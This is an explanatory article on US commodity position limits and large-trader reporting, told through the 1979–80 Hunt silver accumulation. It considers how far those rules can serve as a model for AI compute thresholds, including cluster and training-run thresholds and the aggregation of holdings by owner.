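# Position limits and large-trader reporting after the 1980 Hunt silver corner as a model for thresholds on AI compute

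## Futures positions, corners and AI computing capacity

US regulators monitor and restrain large holdings in commodity futures mainly through position limits, which cap what one speculator may hold, and large-trader reports, which identify big holders to the regulator. Silver had no limits until 1979, when members of the Hunt family of Texas and their associates were building up an enormous holding of the metal. The price collapsed early in 1980, and several of the largest US brokerage firms faced heavy losses on the family's accounts, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission staff report *The Silver Crisis of 1980* (1982). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, then made exchanges set limits for every commodity that lacked them.

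Since 2023, governments have begun to set numerical thresholds for another scarce input, the computing power ("compute") used for artificial intelligence. How far the silver rules can serve as a model depends on what a threshold is for and who can see a holding grow.

### One silver contract

A futures contract is a standard, exchange-traded agreement to buy or sell a set quantity at a set price on a later date. The silver contract on Comex, the New York metals exchange, covers 5,000 troy ounces. Under the current rules, set out in CME Group's *Silver Futures*, the seller fulfills the contract by delivering five bars of roughly 1,000 ounces each, at least 99.9 percent pure and of an approved brand, on any business day of the delivery month.

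Suppose Ana buys one March contract from Ben at $20 an ounce, or $100,000 for the contract's 5,000 ounces of silver. Ana is "long" and gains if the price rises; Ben is "short" and gains if it falls. At $21, Ana is $5,000 ahead and Ben is $5,000 behind. Neither has to handle any silver, because Ana can cancel her obligation by selling a March contract to someone else, and Ben can cancel his by buying one. Nearly everyone does this. In a 1981 report to Congress, reprinted by the SEC staff, the CFTC put deliveries at only 2 to 3 percent of futures transactions. Open interest is the number of contracts that nobody has yet cancelled or delivered on. If Ana sells to Carla, open interest stays the same because Carla takes Ana's place. If Ben then buys from Carla, it drops by one.

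Instead of the full $100,000, each side deposits margin, typically about 5 percent of the contract's value in that period. Here that is $5,000, so a one-dollar fall in the price of silver wipes out Ana's deposit. Gains and losses reach the accounts at the end of each trading day. If Ana's balance falls to a lower "maintenance" level, the broker issues a margin call, and Ana must restore the original deposit or have the position sold. Exchanges raise margins when prices swing. Between September 1979 and March 1980, the speculative margin on a Comex silver contract ranged from $2,000 to $75,000. Even so, at the highest rate in force at the end of December 1979, a deposit of $30,000 controlled silver worth more than $170,000.

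Ana and Ben do not have to trust each other, because after the trade a clearinghouse becomes the seller to every buyer and the buyer to every seller. It deals only with its member firms, so each customer needs a clearing broker (in US law, usually a futures commission merchant) to carry and guarantee the position. If Ana cannot pay, the broker sells the position. If the market is moving too fast for that, the broker covers the shortfall with its own capital. This arrangement exists to ensure that contracts are honored, but it also means that every futures position is on the books of a firm that has a record of the account and its own money at risk.

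### How a corner works

The CFTC defines a corner as having enough control of a commodity to manipulate its price or, in the extreme case, holding contracts for the delivery of more of it than is available. A small example with invented numbers shows how owning a metal and holding futures contracts for it work together.

Suppose silver trades at $10 an ounce and approved depositories hold 1,000,000 ounces. This is the deliverable supply, the silver that meets the contract's terms and can be delivered in time. There is plenty of other silver in the world, including tableware and bars of unapproved brands, but turning it into approved bars takes weeks. A trader buys 700,000 of the ounces in the depositories and also holds 150 long contracts for March, which are claims on another 750,000. As March ends, the shorts owe 750,000 ounces but can find only 300,000 that the trader does not own, enough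 to settle 60 contracts. The shorts on the other 90 must either buy silver from the trader and deliver it straight back, or buy back their contracts from the trader. If the trader asks $16, they pay $6 an ounce more than they sold for, or $2.7 million in all.

Write S for the deliverable supply, H for the metal the trader owns and L for the metal the trader's contracts call for. The amount that the shorts can get from nobody else is then

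L + H − S = 750,000 + 700,000 − 1,000,000 = 450,000 ounces.

Without the metal, the figure turns negative and the shorts can find their silver elsewhere. The contracts matter too, because nobody is obliged to buy from a trader who holds only metal. A futures exchange may know only L, in which case it cannot calculate the figure. The CFTC's general counsel testified in *Speculative Position Limits and Metals* (Berkovitz, 2010) that at the end of 1979 the Hunts and a second group of traders owned over half of the deliverable stocks in Comex's depositories and held March contracts for 122 percent of the total there. Treated as one holder, they had a surplus claim of more than 70 percent of the stocks.

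Corners are hard to complete. Given a few more weeks, the shorts could melt down silver teapots and deliver the metal. The trader in the example also receives the 300,000 ounces that the shorts did deliver, which leaves a million ounces to sell once nobody is forced to buy. If the metal cost $10 an ounce on average and the price drops to $8, the trader loses $2 million of the $2.7 million gain. A trader who had borrowed to buy the metal would also face repeated calls for cash as the price fell.

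### Reporting, explaining and stopping

A *reportable level* is the position size at which a trader's holdings must be reported to the regulator. It does not limit how much a trader can buy. The CFTC sets it anywhere from 25 contracts to over 1,000, depending on the market, and the reported positions usually add up to 70 to 90 percent of open interest.

When a trader's position reaches an *accountability level*, the exchange may ask the trader to explain it, including the strategy and any commercial risk it offsets, and may order the trader not to enlarge it. A *position limit* is the largest speculative position a trader may hold, and it applies without any inquiry by the exchange. Businesses can exceed the limit with a hedge exemption, as when a refiner sells futures to protect the value of silver in its vault.

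Comex used both tools in 2010. By Berkovitz's figures, it had a limit of 1,500 silver contracts (7.5 million ounces) in the spot month, when delivery falls due, and an accountability level of 6,000 contracts for any single month and for all months together. The hard limit covered the month in which a corner would take effect. CFTC rules at the time also capped spot-month limits at a quarter of the estimated deliverable supply. In the invented market, that would be 250,000 ounces, or 50 contracts, and L + H − S would be −50,000. The trader could still corner silver, but only by owning more than three quarters of the deliverable metal outright. That would be much more expensive, and a limit on futures would not prevent it.

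Position limits and large-trader reporting don't work without aggregation, which the CFTC's *Futures Glossary* describes as combining all the futures positions that one trader, or a group acting in concert, owns or controls. Without it, a trader could evade a 50-contract limit by holding 150 contracts in six accounts of 25 each.

### Measuring a holding of compute

An accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100, is a chip built for the calculations used to train and run AI models. Xing (2026), in *AI Token Futures Market*, puts the H100's price at about $25,000 before the 2023 shortage and over $40,000 during it. Developers of large models connect thousands of accelerators with fast networking to form a training cluster, so that they can all work on one model.

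Two measures of compute are easy to confuse, since both count operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic. *Operations per second* is a rate and describes what a cluster can do, even on a day when it stands idle. An H100 manages about 10^15 at the 16-bit precision common in training, so 100,000 of them have a peak rate of 10^20. *Total operations* is an amount and describes what a training run used:

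total operations = peak rate × share of the peak achieved × seconds of running.

If the 100,000 chips run at 40 percent of their peak speed, they perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A cluster a tenth as large would take about 290 days to do the same.

Governments have set thresholds on both measures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a reporting requirement in the October 2023 US executive order on AI for clusters above 10^20 operations per second with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. For total training operations, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites thresholds of 10^26 in the same order and 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) treats the cluster rule as a different type of threshold from the training rule, and a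 company can cross one without crossing the other. With 10,000 H100s, a developer could pass 10^26 operations in under ten months while staying well below the cluster threshold. A company with ten times as many might use them only to answer customers' questions and never pass a training threshold.

A cluster's computing rate resembles a silver position more closely than a training run's total operations do. The rate describes what somebody holds, so it can be measured before any training starts. Total operations accumulate only as a run proceeds, and according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, none of the existing rules includes an independent technical means of checking the total that a developer reports.

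Even the rate is a less fixed unit than the ounce. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, so the number of chips that make up 10^20 depends on which precision the rule specifies. Futures regulators also add up positions by owner, whereas the 2023 order counted by cluster. At 16-bit precision, a company with five unconnected clusters of 60,000 H100s each would own 300,000 accelerators, three times the threshold, though no single cluster would exceed it.

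### Price and capability

The case for monitoring silver traders rests on their effect on prices, not on what they might do with the metal. Since 1936 the Commodity Exchange Act has directed regulators to curb speculation that causes "sudden or unreasonable fluctuations" in commodity prices. After the silver crisis, the CFTC also stressed the risk from falling prices, arguing that a market can absorb only so much selling when a very large position has to be liquidated.

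Most of the worry about accelerators concerns the AI systems they can be used to build. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls compute a core determinant of what AI systems can do and would have governments treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, would require owners to report chip clusters. Training compute is also a practical measure because it correlates with a model's capabilities and potential risks and, as *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) notes, is easier to quantify than other inputs. Few people would have to report. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, would exclude consumer-scale and non-AI chips, since only large companies operate at the scale that concerns them.

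The two reasons call for different kinds of threshold. Power over price depends on a share. If the deliverable supply of silver doubles, the same position becomes half as threatening, so a limit can sensibly be a fraction of that supply. Capability depends on an absolute amount, because a cluster that can train a dangerous model can do so however many other clusters exist. But the amount that matters will change. Heim and Koessler cite an objection by Hooker that training compute may be a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds built on it may quickly go out of date. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projected in April 2025 that 165 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10^26, so a regulator who set a threshold at either level and never updated it would end up supervising many models.

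To profit from a corner, a trader has to return to the market, first to squeeze the shorts and then to sell the metal, whereas the owner of a training cluster benefits by using it and never has to return to the market.

Market power is still a reason to watch compute, though a secondary one. The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) describes compute as scarce and priced mostly in opaque private deals, with dominant firms that may be able to influence prices. The agency also asks about position limits and accountability levels for compute contracts, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2026). Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* calls the business an oligopoly. Xing attributes over 80 percent of the hardware market to Nvidia and concludes that the company largely sets chip prices.

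That is a seller's power, and a buyer who hoards accelerators is in a weaker position than the silver trader. No short sellers have to deliver H100s by a set date, so in the terms used above the hoarder has H without L. The hoard also loses value, because a new generation of chips arrives every 18 to 24 months. Heavy buying can still raise prices for everybody else. Fortune (2026) reported that contract prices for memory chips, which AI systems need in quantity, were heading for a rise of 58 to 63 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Strong demand and a fixed number of silicon wafers were enough to cause this.

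No published work appears to compare commodity position rules with compute thresholds. The closest is Herman (2026), *Mutual Funds and Commodity Pools for GPU-Backed Assets*, which applies the law of market manipulation to funds built on AI chips and lists *Minpeco v. Hunt*, a lawsuit arising from the silver affair, among its cases. Herman examines whether, and on what terms, such funds could be lawful.

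## The Hunt silver accumulation of 1979–80 and who could see it

Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt, sons of the Texas oilman H.L. Hunt, began buying silver in the early 1970s, when it cost about $2 an ounce. They thought it was underpriced and wanted protection from inflation at a time when US citizens could not own gold, according to *The Hunt Family Silver Venture*, a chronology based on the economist Jeffrey Williams's book *Manipulation on Trial* (1995). Unlike most futures traders, they sometimes took delivery of the metal. At the start of 1979 they had 37 million ounces of bullion and long futures contracts for another 25 million.

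### The buildup

In July 1979 the brothers and two Saudi partners formed International Metals Investment Co. (IMIC), a Bermuda company. During August and September it built a futures position of about 50 million ounces at one broker, Merrill Lynch. The House Committee on Agriculture's *Futures Trading Act of 1982* (1982), a report on the bill of that name, puts the whole Hunt group's net long position (long contracts minus short ones) on September 30 at 24,722 contracts, or more than 120 million ounces.

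By the end of December, Bunker, Herbert and IMIC held more than 195 million ounces, about half in futures and half in bullion. Handy & Harman, then the leading source of silver statistics, put reported stocks in the United States at 339.6 million ounces. Its estimate for the whole world, which included a good deal of conjecture, was 1.3 billion. SEC staff used the world estimate to calculate that the Hunt position equaled about 15 percent of world stocks. That percentage overstates how much silver they owned, because the futures were claims on metal that still belonged to others. The bullion alone came to 7 or 8 percent.

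Some sources give much larger figures. *A Tale of Two Silver Markets-and Two Disasters* says the Hunts controlled "more than 69 percent of the world's silver supply" in January 1980. Based on Handy & Harman's estimate of that supply, this would be about 900 million ounces, more than four times what the SEC staff found at year-end. A percentage that high makes sense only as a share of a much smaller total. The Hunts' futures did call for about 76 percent of the silver certified for delivery by the two main US exchanges, Comex and the Chicago Board of Trade, which was the share that mattered to short sellers.

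Silver cost less than $10 an ounce before August 1, 1979, and $34.45 on December 31. On January 17, 1980, it went above $50, which gave the Hunts' silver an apparent value of $9.8 billion, although nobody could have sold that much at that price. The rising price paid for further buying. At year-end, each $1 rise in the price brought Bunker, Herbert and IMIC about $97 million in cash from their futures. The brothers had received about $1.4 billion this way by the end of December, and they could also borrow against their bullion.

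### From futures to metal

During the autumn the Hunts began to convert their futures into metal. They stood for delivery on some contracts and traded others through *exchanges for physicals*, private deals in which one side hands over metal and the other futures contracts.

Their largest such deal was with Philipp Brothers, a subsidiary of Engelhard Minerals & Chemicals. The firm owned a large stock of silver and had sold about 12,000 contracts short as a hedge. When the price rose, its silver gained value as the futures lost it, but it had to pay the futures losses in cash every day. It feared that a further rise could require another $3 billion in margin, which it did not have. In mid-January 1980 it agreed to sell the Hunts 28.5 million ounces at about $36 each, with deliveries running until July. In return it took over 5,698 of the Hunts' long contracts, which cancelled the same number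 of its own shorts.

In the earlier formula, L fell by 28.5 million ounces and H was due to rise by the same amount. Anyone watching only the futures would have thought the Hunts were retreating. Their net position fell from 24,722 contracts at the end of September to about 20,000 at year-end and 1,444 on April 2, 1980. The House Committee on Agriculture estimated that they still owned 150 million ounces of bullion on that last date. Most of their holding had become an off-exchange position, meaning private contracts or physical goods that the exchange does not see.

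The Hunts had also arranged forward purchases of silver (privately negotiated contracts for later delivery) in London and Zurich. In March 1980, a Chicago banker seeking loans for them told Barclays that the brothers had turned toward Europe as the American exchanges tightened their rules.

### The fall

On January 21, 1980, Comex stopped all silver trading except trades that closed existing positions. The next day the price dropped by about $10, to $34. It stayed between $31 and $38.50 for six weeks, then fell from $29.75 on March 10 to $10.80 on March 27.

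The Hunts now had to pay cash to cover their futures losses every day, and taking delivery was expensive too. If they had bought a contract at $10 an ounce and silver stood at $35 when it fell due, they needed $35 in cash for each ounce, because they had already withdrawn the $25 gain. Their silver-related loans rose from $522 million on January 17 to $1.4 billion on March 27, while Morgan Guaranty, Barclays, Deutsche Bank and others turned them down.

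On March 17 the Hunt brothers told the broker Bache that they lacked the cash for a $44 million margin call. By March 26 they had stopped paying all six of the large securities firms that carried their accounts. They also had to pay Engelhard $434 million on March 31 under the January deal. When they defaulted, the brothers and IMIC had about $1.75 billion in silver debts, excluding margin calls.

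Engelhard settled for 8.5 million ounces of silver that the Hunts had posted as collateral and a fifth of the brothers' oil licenses in the Beaufort Sea. It also kept the silver it had not yet delivered. Placid Oil, a company owned by Hunt family trusts, took on the other debts. It borrowed $1.1 billion from 13 banks and repaid the brothers' creditors, including the brokers.

### Twenty brokers

The Hunts traded through about 20 clearing brokers. Six were large securities firms, which at year-end carried 17,444 silver contracts for the family, most of them at Bache and Merrill Lynch. The SEC staff found that executives at the firms with the largest positions knew a good deal about the Hunts' reputation for wealth, but not how much silver the family held elsewhere, how much it owed, when the debts fell due or how much cash it had. The executives did not insist that the Hunts tell them or ask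 one another.

E.F. Hutton's credit committee approved Bunker Hunt in September 1979 for positions that required up to $25 million in margin, and in December for loans of up to $100 million. Both times, the only document it had was a form he had filled in. He listed total assets and net worth of $400 million each and made no entries for debts. For general details of any commodity account with another broker, he wrote only "Bache." A senior vice president later testified that it was "almost common knowledge that they [the Hunts] were billionaires."

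Merrill Lynch considered asking for a written guarantee covering all the Hunt accounts but dropped the idea, partly because the Hunts had reacted badly to earlier requests.

Bache earned about $520,000 from the Hunts in the first half of its 1980 financial year, which hardly explains the risk it took. At the end of December, a $7.47 fall in the price of silver would have wiped out the family's equity at the firm, and a further $3.40 fall would have produced deficits equal to the book value of Bache's parent company. In January, the price often moved by more than $4 in a day.

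The firms misjudged even the accounts on their own books. The exchanges let the price for immediate delivery (the spot price) fall freely, but for much of March they limited the fall in contracts for later months to $1 a day. By mid-March the official prices of those later contracts averaged more than $10 above spot, and nobody would buy at them. Brokers still used them to value customers' positions, and the exchanges, the SEC and the CFTC knew about the practice and tolerated it. On March 14 IMIC's account at Merrill Lynch showed a surplus of $170 million by this method, though it had a deficit of $34 million at spot prices.

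### The Conti accounts

A second set of buyers appeared in the summer of 1979, mostly foreigners trading through the broker ContiCommodity Services. Investigators came to call them the Conti group. It included Naji Nahas, a Brazilian investor; Banque Populaire Suisse, a Swiss bank; Gilion Financial, a Geneva account; and Norton Waltuch, who worked for the broker. Most of them had not traded US futures on this scale before. The House Committee on Agriculture estimated that their positions peaked on November 30 at 7,741 contracts, or 38.7 million ounces. They also moved into physical silver, and owned 37.8 million ounces of it by early April 1980.

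The committee called this an estimate because foreign traders in metals did not have to file one of the standard forms that the CFTC required for a new position. Many also traded through omnibus accounts, in which a foreign bank or broker pools its customers' trades under its own name. The CFTC worked hard to find out who owned these accounts, and returned to the problem after the crisis.

The broker knew little more. ContiCommodity's chairman, Walter Goldschmidt, testified at a Senate hearing in June 1980 that he had no idea whom Banque Populaire represented, but saw no reason for concern because it was the fourth-largest bank in Switzerland (Senate Committee on Agriculture, Nutrition, and Forestry, *Price Volatility in the Silver Futures Market*, 1980). When Senator Donald Stewart asked whether such an account would suit somebody who wanted to squeeze the market in secret, Goldschmidt agreed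 that it "might be one of the ways." He also testified that his customers' futures positions had declined after September, which does not fit the committee's estimate of a peak at the end of November.

Whether the two groups worked together matters a great deal for aggregation, because their combined claim on Comex's silver at the end of 1979 made them either one very dangerous holder or two less dangerous ones. Herbert Hunt denied any connection. But SEC staff found that Nahas lent the Hunts $29.5 million between January 17 and March 27. When Bunker announced a plan on March 26 to issue silver-backed bonds, his partners included members of the Conti group. This is good evidence that the groups were cooperating by early 1980, when both were losing money, but weaker evidence that they had planned their purchases together the summer before.

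### What the exchanges knew and did

Comex's board formed a special committee on silver on October 3, 1979. On October 22 the committee asked the Conti traders to cut their December position by 500 contracts a week. It questioned Herbert Hunt on November 6. According to *The Hunt Family Silver Venture*, he said that he had no physical silver and did not intend to take delivery. The first claim is hard to believe because at the end of July, by the SEC staff's account, Bache had about $33 million on loan to Bunker, Herbert and one of their companies, secured by 1,133 warehouse receipts for silver. In December Bunker took delivery on 400 contracts at Hutton alone.

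So Comex knew who the big buyers were at least three months before the price peaked. Goldschmidt told the Senate committee that anyone could have discovered the size of the positions in September because the clearinghouses knew it, although he had not discovered it himself.

The Chicago Board of Trade acted first, setting a limit of 600 contracts on October 25. Comex, where most silver futures traded, waited until January 7, then set limits of 500 contracts for the nearest delivery months and 2,000 for all months together. The price had already risen from about $16 in late November to almost $39 on January 2. According to Berkovitz, Comex explained that a few holders seemed to be using futures "as a vehicle to acquire silver bullion," and that with less silver in its depositories "previously acceptable magnitude of positions became unacceptable." Two weeks later, Comex allowed only trades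 that closed positions, and the Chicago exchange did the same for the nearby months. On January 23, when nobody could open a new speculative position anymore, Comex told brokers to count the accounts of Bunker, Herbert, their brother Lamar and Herbert's son Douglas together with IMIC's.

The exchanges had raised margins throughout, Comex six times and Chicago seven. This did little to restrain the Hunts while the price was rising, because holders of long contracts were receiving cash every day. Goldschmidt argued that higher margins instead drove out smaller traders, and that prices swing more in a thinner market. The trading figures are consistent with his argument. Between August and January, average daily volume in Comex silver fell by 56 percent and open interest by 31 percent. High margins did hurt the Hunts once the price began to fall. On February 4 Comex doubled the deposit on positions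 as large as those the Hunts held at some brokers, from $30,000 to $60,000 a contract.

It is uncertain how much these measures did to bring down the price. The price fell on January 22, one day after the trading restriction, but high prices had also cut industrial demand and brought large amounts of old silver onto the market. The House Committee on Agriculture judged the short-term effect of the exchanges' actions mostly unclear, but was more confident that the rules had made it hard for the big buyers to keep acquiring silver through futures.

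### The interests of board members

The Hunts and others accused exchange board members of changing the rules to save themselves. Some board members, or their employers, had large short positions in silver and were paying out cash every day as the price rose.

The House committee's staff found that on the days when Comex imposed its limits and stopped new buying, the board members with reportable positions were mostly net short. But nearly all of their large short positions were hedges against silver they owned, and counting that silver, the board as a group was net long for most of the period. They would not have made a speculative profit from a fall in the silver price, but they would have stopped paying margin and interest, which was worth a great deal to a dealer in Philipp Brothers' situation. The CFTC's chairman wrote in 1982 that the agency's own review "failed to uncover evidence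 that would prove conflicts of interest."

The motives are hard to separate because the dealers' shortage of cash was also a legitimate worry for an exchange. Robert Martin, a CFTC commissioner, told Reason's *Money* column that the agency's main concern was shorts "who were not going to be able to perform." A later rule change, made as prices fell, more clearly helped a member. On March 25 Bache asked Comex to reduce margins, and the next day Comex cut them by a third, which freed about $80 million for Bache. The SEC staff thought an exchange should not have that power without outside oversight.

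### Washington and the public

The CFTC had the best view of silver futures through its large-trader reports. Its staff had warned of concentration in silver by October 1979, and the later official history of the Hunts' trading relied mainly on reports the agency already had on file.

The CFTC also knew the family. In 1977 it had sued seven Hunts, alleging that they broke position limits in soybeans through accounts in several names. The family's contracts for May delivery alone came to 10.8 million bushels. According to Quimbee's case summary, *CFTC v. Hunt*, some of the accounts were in the names of children who had no money for the purchases and took no part in them, and Herbert had traded in a similar way through Douglas. The court found that the family had violated the limits. At the end of November 1979, with silver rising, a federal judge in *Hunt v. Commodity Futures Trading Com'n*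 (1979) described the Hunts as large traders whom the agency had been investigating "for several years."

Little of this reached the agencies that would have to deal with a default. Volcker (1980), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, testified that he had asked other agencies about silver in the fall of 1979, when the first rumors appeared, and learned almost nothing beyond what was already public. He did not know the size of the Hunt position or of any bank lending against silver. His first warning of serious trouble came at midday on March 26, in an urgent call from a brokerage firm. He heard about the Engelhard debt late on a Friday, with payment due the following Monday. Even then, he said, precise figures were hard to get. The heads of the responsible agencies did not meet until the market was collapsing.

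The public had heard rumors, and by January newspapers had reported that the Hunts' trading worried the Comex board. But until March 27 nobody had disclosed how large the positions were or how much the brokers stood to lose, even though each of the six securities firms was a public company or the main subsidiary of one.

Other traders lost money because they did not know this. Minpeco, a Peruvian mining company, sold silver short in October and November 1979 and began losing money in December. Merrill Lynch and Hutton, the brokers that had advised it to sell, were both carrying long positions for the Hunts.

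### Knowing and acting

In the futures market, the main failure was in how regulators and exchanges responded to what they knew. By October the CFTC and both exchanges knew that a few traders held extraordinary positions, and one exchange thought this serious enough to limit such positions. The House Committee on Agriculture found no consensus within the CFTC on how to respond. It also found that regulators and exchanges disagreed so much about what counts as a market emergency that regulation became less effective.

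Silver futures in 1979 had large-trader reporting but no position limits. In 1974 Congress had asked the new CFTC to regulate silver futures effectively from its first day. Berkovitz recounts that an advisory committee then recommended replacing position limits with better monitoring. The agency's own economists disagreed in 1977 and favored limits where large positions could unduly influence a market. When the reports later showed silver positions growing, no threshold required anyone to act, and each official could reasonably hope that the problem would pass.

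A limit set in advance would have constrained the Hunt group early in its buying. The two emergency limits together allowed 2,600 contracts, about a tenth of what the group held in September. Imposing a limit late is also harder on everyone. Goldschmidt thought silver should have had limits all along, but he opposed applying them to existing positions because holders would have to sell.

However, the authorities did not have the facts about the bullion, the loans or the names behind the Swiss accounts. Each bank and broker knew its own loans, but no agency tried to add them up until the last week of March, when the Hunts had already stopped paying. Futures limits would have slowed the accumulation of metal, because much of it came from deliveries and exchanges for physicals, but they could not have prevented cash purchases in London or Zurich.

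### Was it a corner?

The CFTC took five years to bring charges. In 1985 it accused Bunker, Herbert and four associates of manipulating the silver market. *Hunt Brothers Accused of Manipulating Silver Futures in ’79 and ’80*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the scheme had cost the two brothers more than $1 billion. *Hunts Charged With Illegal Silver Trading*, in the same newspaper, reported the complaint's main allegation that the defendants had bought over 100 million ounces of bullion in little more than six months and driven the price artificially high.

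Minpeco sued in 1981 for $750 million. The defendants in *MINPECO, SA v. Conticommodity Services, Inc* (1987) included the Hunts, IMIC, the Conti traders, several brokers and both exchanges. *MINPECO, SA v. Hunt* (1988) records that the judge ruled for Comex without a trial. The Hunts went before a jury in February 1988. The jury found that they and their co-defendants had manipulated the market, and it awarded Minpeco $192 million, according to *The Hunt Family Silver Venture*. In 1989 Bunker Hunt settled with the CFTC, paying $10 million and accepting a ban from commodity trading.

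The Hunts always denied trying to corner silver. In testimony to Congress in May 1980, reprinted as *W. Herbert Hunt on the Great Silver Swindle*, Herbert described himself as an investor who had expected a weakening economy and rampant inflation to ruin soft currencies. The family's record partly supports this. The brothers had been buying silver since it was cheap, had taken delivery years before any squeeze, and from 1977 had tried to buy silver-mining companies.

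Some economists, including Williams, also doubt that it was a corner, and several facts in the official reports support them. A trader who corners a market wants to sell to the trapped shorts at the peak. The Hunts were still buying in the week of the peak, and the Engelhard deal left them with more silver and a debt of about $1 billion. Their futures position was also smaller at the end of December than at the end of September, although the price had roughly doubled. Others also wanted precious metals that winter, amid high inflation, a weak dollar, revolution in Iran and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

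None of this clears the Hunts, because their futures position shrank partly as they took delivery of the metal, which left less for everyone who owed silver. The House Committee on Agriculture thought this conversion of futures into metal had helped to raise the price. Volcker saw evidence of an attempt to control the supply and pointed out that many corners fail, so the brothers' losses prove little about their intent. The committee could not establish the precise influence of either group but thought it reasonable to suppose that both had "contributed substantially" to the price rise, and the evidence doesn't seem to support a much stronger conclusion.

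Enforcing a position limit does not require proving intent, which a jury had to decide in the Hunts' case. US officials had made that argument for limits in the 1920s. In 1926 the Grain Futures Administration, a forerunner of the CFTC, reported that heavy trading by a few speculators had caused most of the "wide and erratic" swings in wheat futures the year before. Five of those speculators had each traded more than two million bushels. The agency found no concerted attempt to manipulate the price, but the Secretary of Agriculture still asked for a way to limit such trading.

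## Large-trader reports and position limits after 1980

US regulators were already tracking large futures traders before the Hunts' silver corner. *Reports by Reporting Markets, Futures Commission Merchants, Clearing Members, and Foreign Brokers*, the regulation in the eCFR that makes brokers report their biggest customers' positions every day, dates from January 1976. Limits on grain speculation went back to the 1930s. After 1980 the CFTC extended limits to silver and every other futures market, and it filled several gaps in the reports.

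### Limits before silver

The federal government first restrained futures positions during the First World War, when it persuaded corn traders to accept a voluntary cap of 500,000 bushels. *Position Limits and the Hedge Exemption, Brief Legislative History* (Berkovitz, 2009) describes the debate over permanent limits that followed. In 1921 the House of Representatives voted to make exchanges limit speculative trading, but the Senate refused. The Commodity Exchange Act gave regulators the power to set limits in 1936, and two years later they capped a speculator's position in any one grain at two million bushels, a figure taken from a 1926 study of wheat trading.

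Regulators extended position limits to cotton in 1940 and soybeans in 1951. They had to show only that they reasonably judged a limit necessary to prevent harm from speculation, not that speculation had already harmed the market. When the CFTC took over in 1975, it kept the farm limits and began to oversee silver, gold and copper futures, but set no limits on them.

### Silver limits from 1980 to the present

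On April 4, 1980, about a week after the crash, the CFTC approved the two exchanges' emergency silver limits as regular ones. In 1981 it adopted a general rule requiring exchanges to set limits wherever there was no federal limit. The exchanges proposed the numbers and the CFTC approved them. At first the rule based limits on the positions that speculators "customarily" held, not on how much metal was available for delivery.

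Congress endorsed this policy in the Futures Trading Act of 1982. The House Committee on Agriculture wanted any breach of an approved exchange limit to violate federal law, with criminal penalties for knowing breaches. Its bill also let the CFTC set a different limit for each day of a contract's last month. In an emergency, the agency could apply limits to positions traders already held, a power ContiCommodity's chairman had opposed.

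The limits on Comex silver then loosened in stages. The figures up to 2001 come from Berkovitz.

| Date | Spot month (contracts) | Other months (contracts) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | 500 | limit of 2,000 for all months together |
| August 1984 | 1,500 | limit of 6,000 |
| 1992 | 1,500 | accountability level of 7,500 |
| By 2001 | 1,500 | accountability level of 6,000 |
| 2020 federal rule | 3,000 | no federal limit |

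In 1992 the CFTC began letting exchanges use accountability levels instead of fixed limits. It started with currency and interest-rate futures, where trading had grown so heavy that the agency doubted fixed limits were still needed. Six months later it allowed the same for metals and energy, but only in the months before a contract fell due. This returned some discretion to the exchanges, which had not always used it quickly in 1979. But the exchanges also gained some leverage. In October 1979 Comex could ask the Conti traders to cut their positions, whereas a trader above an accountability level has consented in advance to stop adding contracts if the exchange orders it.

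After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 extended the CFTC's power to set position limits to cover swaps, which are private contracts whose payments depend on a price, such as that of silver. In 2011 the agency set federal limits for 28 contracts, reasoning that Congress had required it to do so whether or not it found the limits necessary. Two industry associations sued, and in September 2012 a federal judge in Washington ruled that the statute was ambiguous on that point and struck down the rule.

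That left federal limits on only nine farm contracts, as the CFTC (2020) acknowledged when it proposed a replacement. The CFTC's final rule, adopted later that year, covers 25 contracts and includes a finding that limits on them are necessary. For silver and the other newly covered commodities, the federal limit applies only in the spot month. FundApps, a compliance software company, lists that limit as 3,000 contracts for Comex silver, or 15 million ounces. The exchange's own limit had been 1,500 contracts.

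### A quarter of deliverable supply

By 1999, the CFTC capped spot-month limits at a quarter of the estimated deliverable supply. Under the current rule, as FindLaw reproduces it, the exchange that lists the contract supplies the estimate. For silver, the estimate behind the 2020 limits was 23,770 contracts, or about 119 million ounces. The CFTC set the silver limit at roughly half of the 5,942 contracts the formula allowed.

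The formula sets a much tighter limit in a small market. Palladium's spot-month limit was 650 contracts in 2010 and is now 50. By 2020 the estimated deliverable supply was only 582 contracts, so the old limit would have let one trader claim more palladium than anyone could deliver.

Under a limit of a quarter of the supply, four speculators who reach it can together claim all of the metal. The formula therefore protects a market only if regulators can tell which accounts to count as one trader.

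### One trader, three brokers

Suppose the deliverable supply of silver is 20 million ounces, or 4,000 contracts, and the exchange sets the spot-month limit at a quarter of that, or 1,000 contracts. Dana, a speculator, has bought 1,070 contracts for March, the current spot month: 450 through broker A, 480 through broker B in the name of a company she owns, and 140 through broker C. She is 70 contracts over the limit, but no single broker can see that.

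At the close of trading, each broker compares its customers' positions with the reportable level, which is 150 contracts for silver under the Code of Federal Regulations. Brokers A and B must report Dana's positions to the CFTC by 9 a.m. on the next business day. Because she has reached 150 contracts for one delivery month, they also report any silver contracts she holds for other months. Broker C reports nothing. The CFTC sees two accounts with a combined 930 contracts and does not yet know that they are connected.

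When an account first becomes reportable, the broker identifies it on Form 102. The broker must report the names of the owners and the people who control the trading by the next morning, and their other details by the third business day. Broker B lists Dana on its form as the person who controls the company's account, which is enough to link that account to hers at broker A.

Broker C may also have to identify Dana. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reportable trading volume level*, an account is also reportable if it trades 50 or more contracts of one product in a day, even if it holds none at the close. The CFTC would learn whose account it was if she bought her 140 contracts in a single day, but not if she bought 35 a day for four days.

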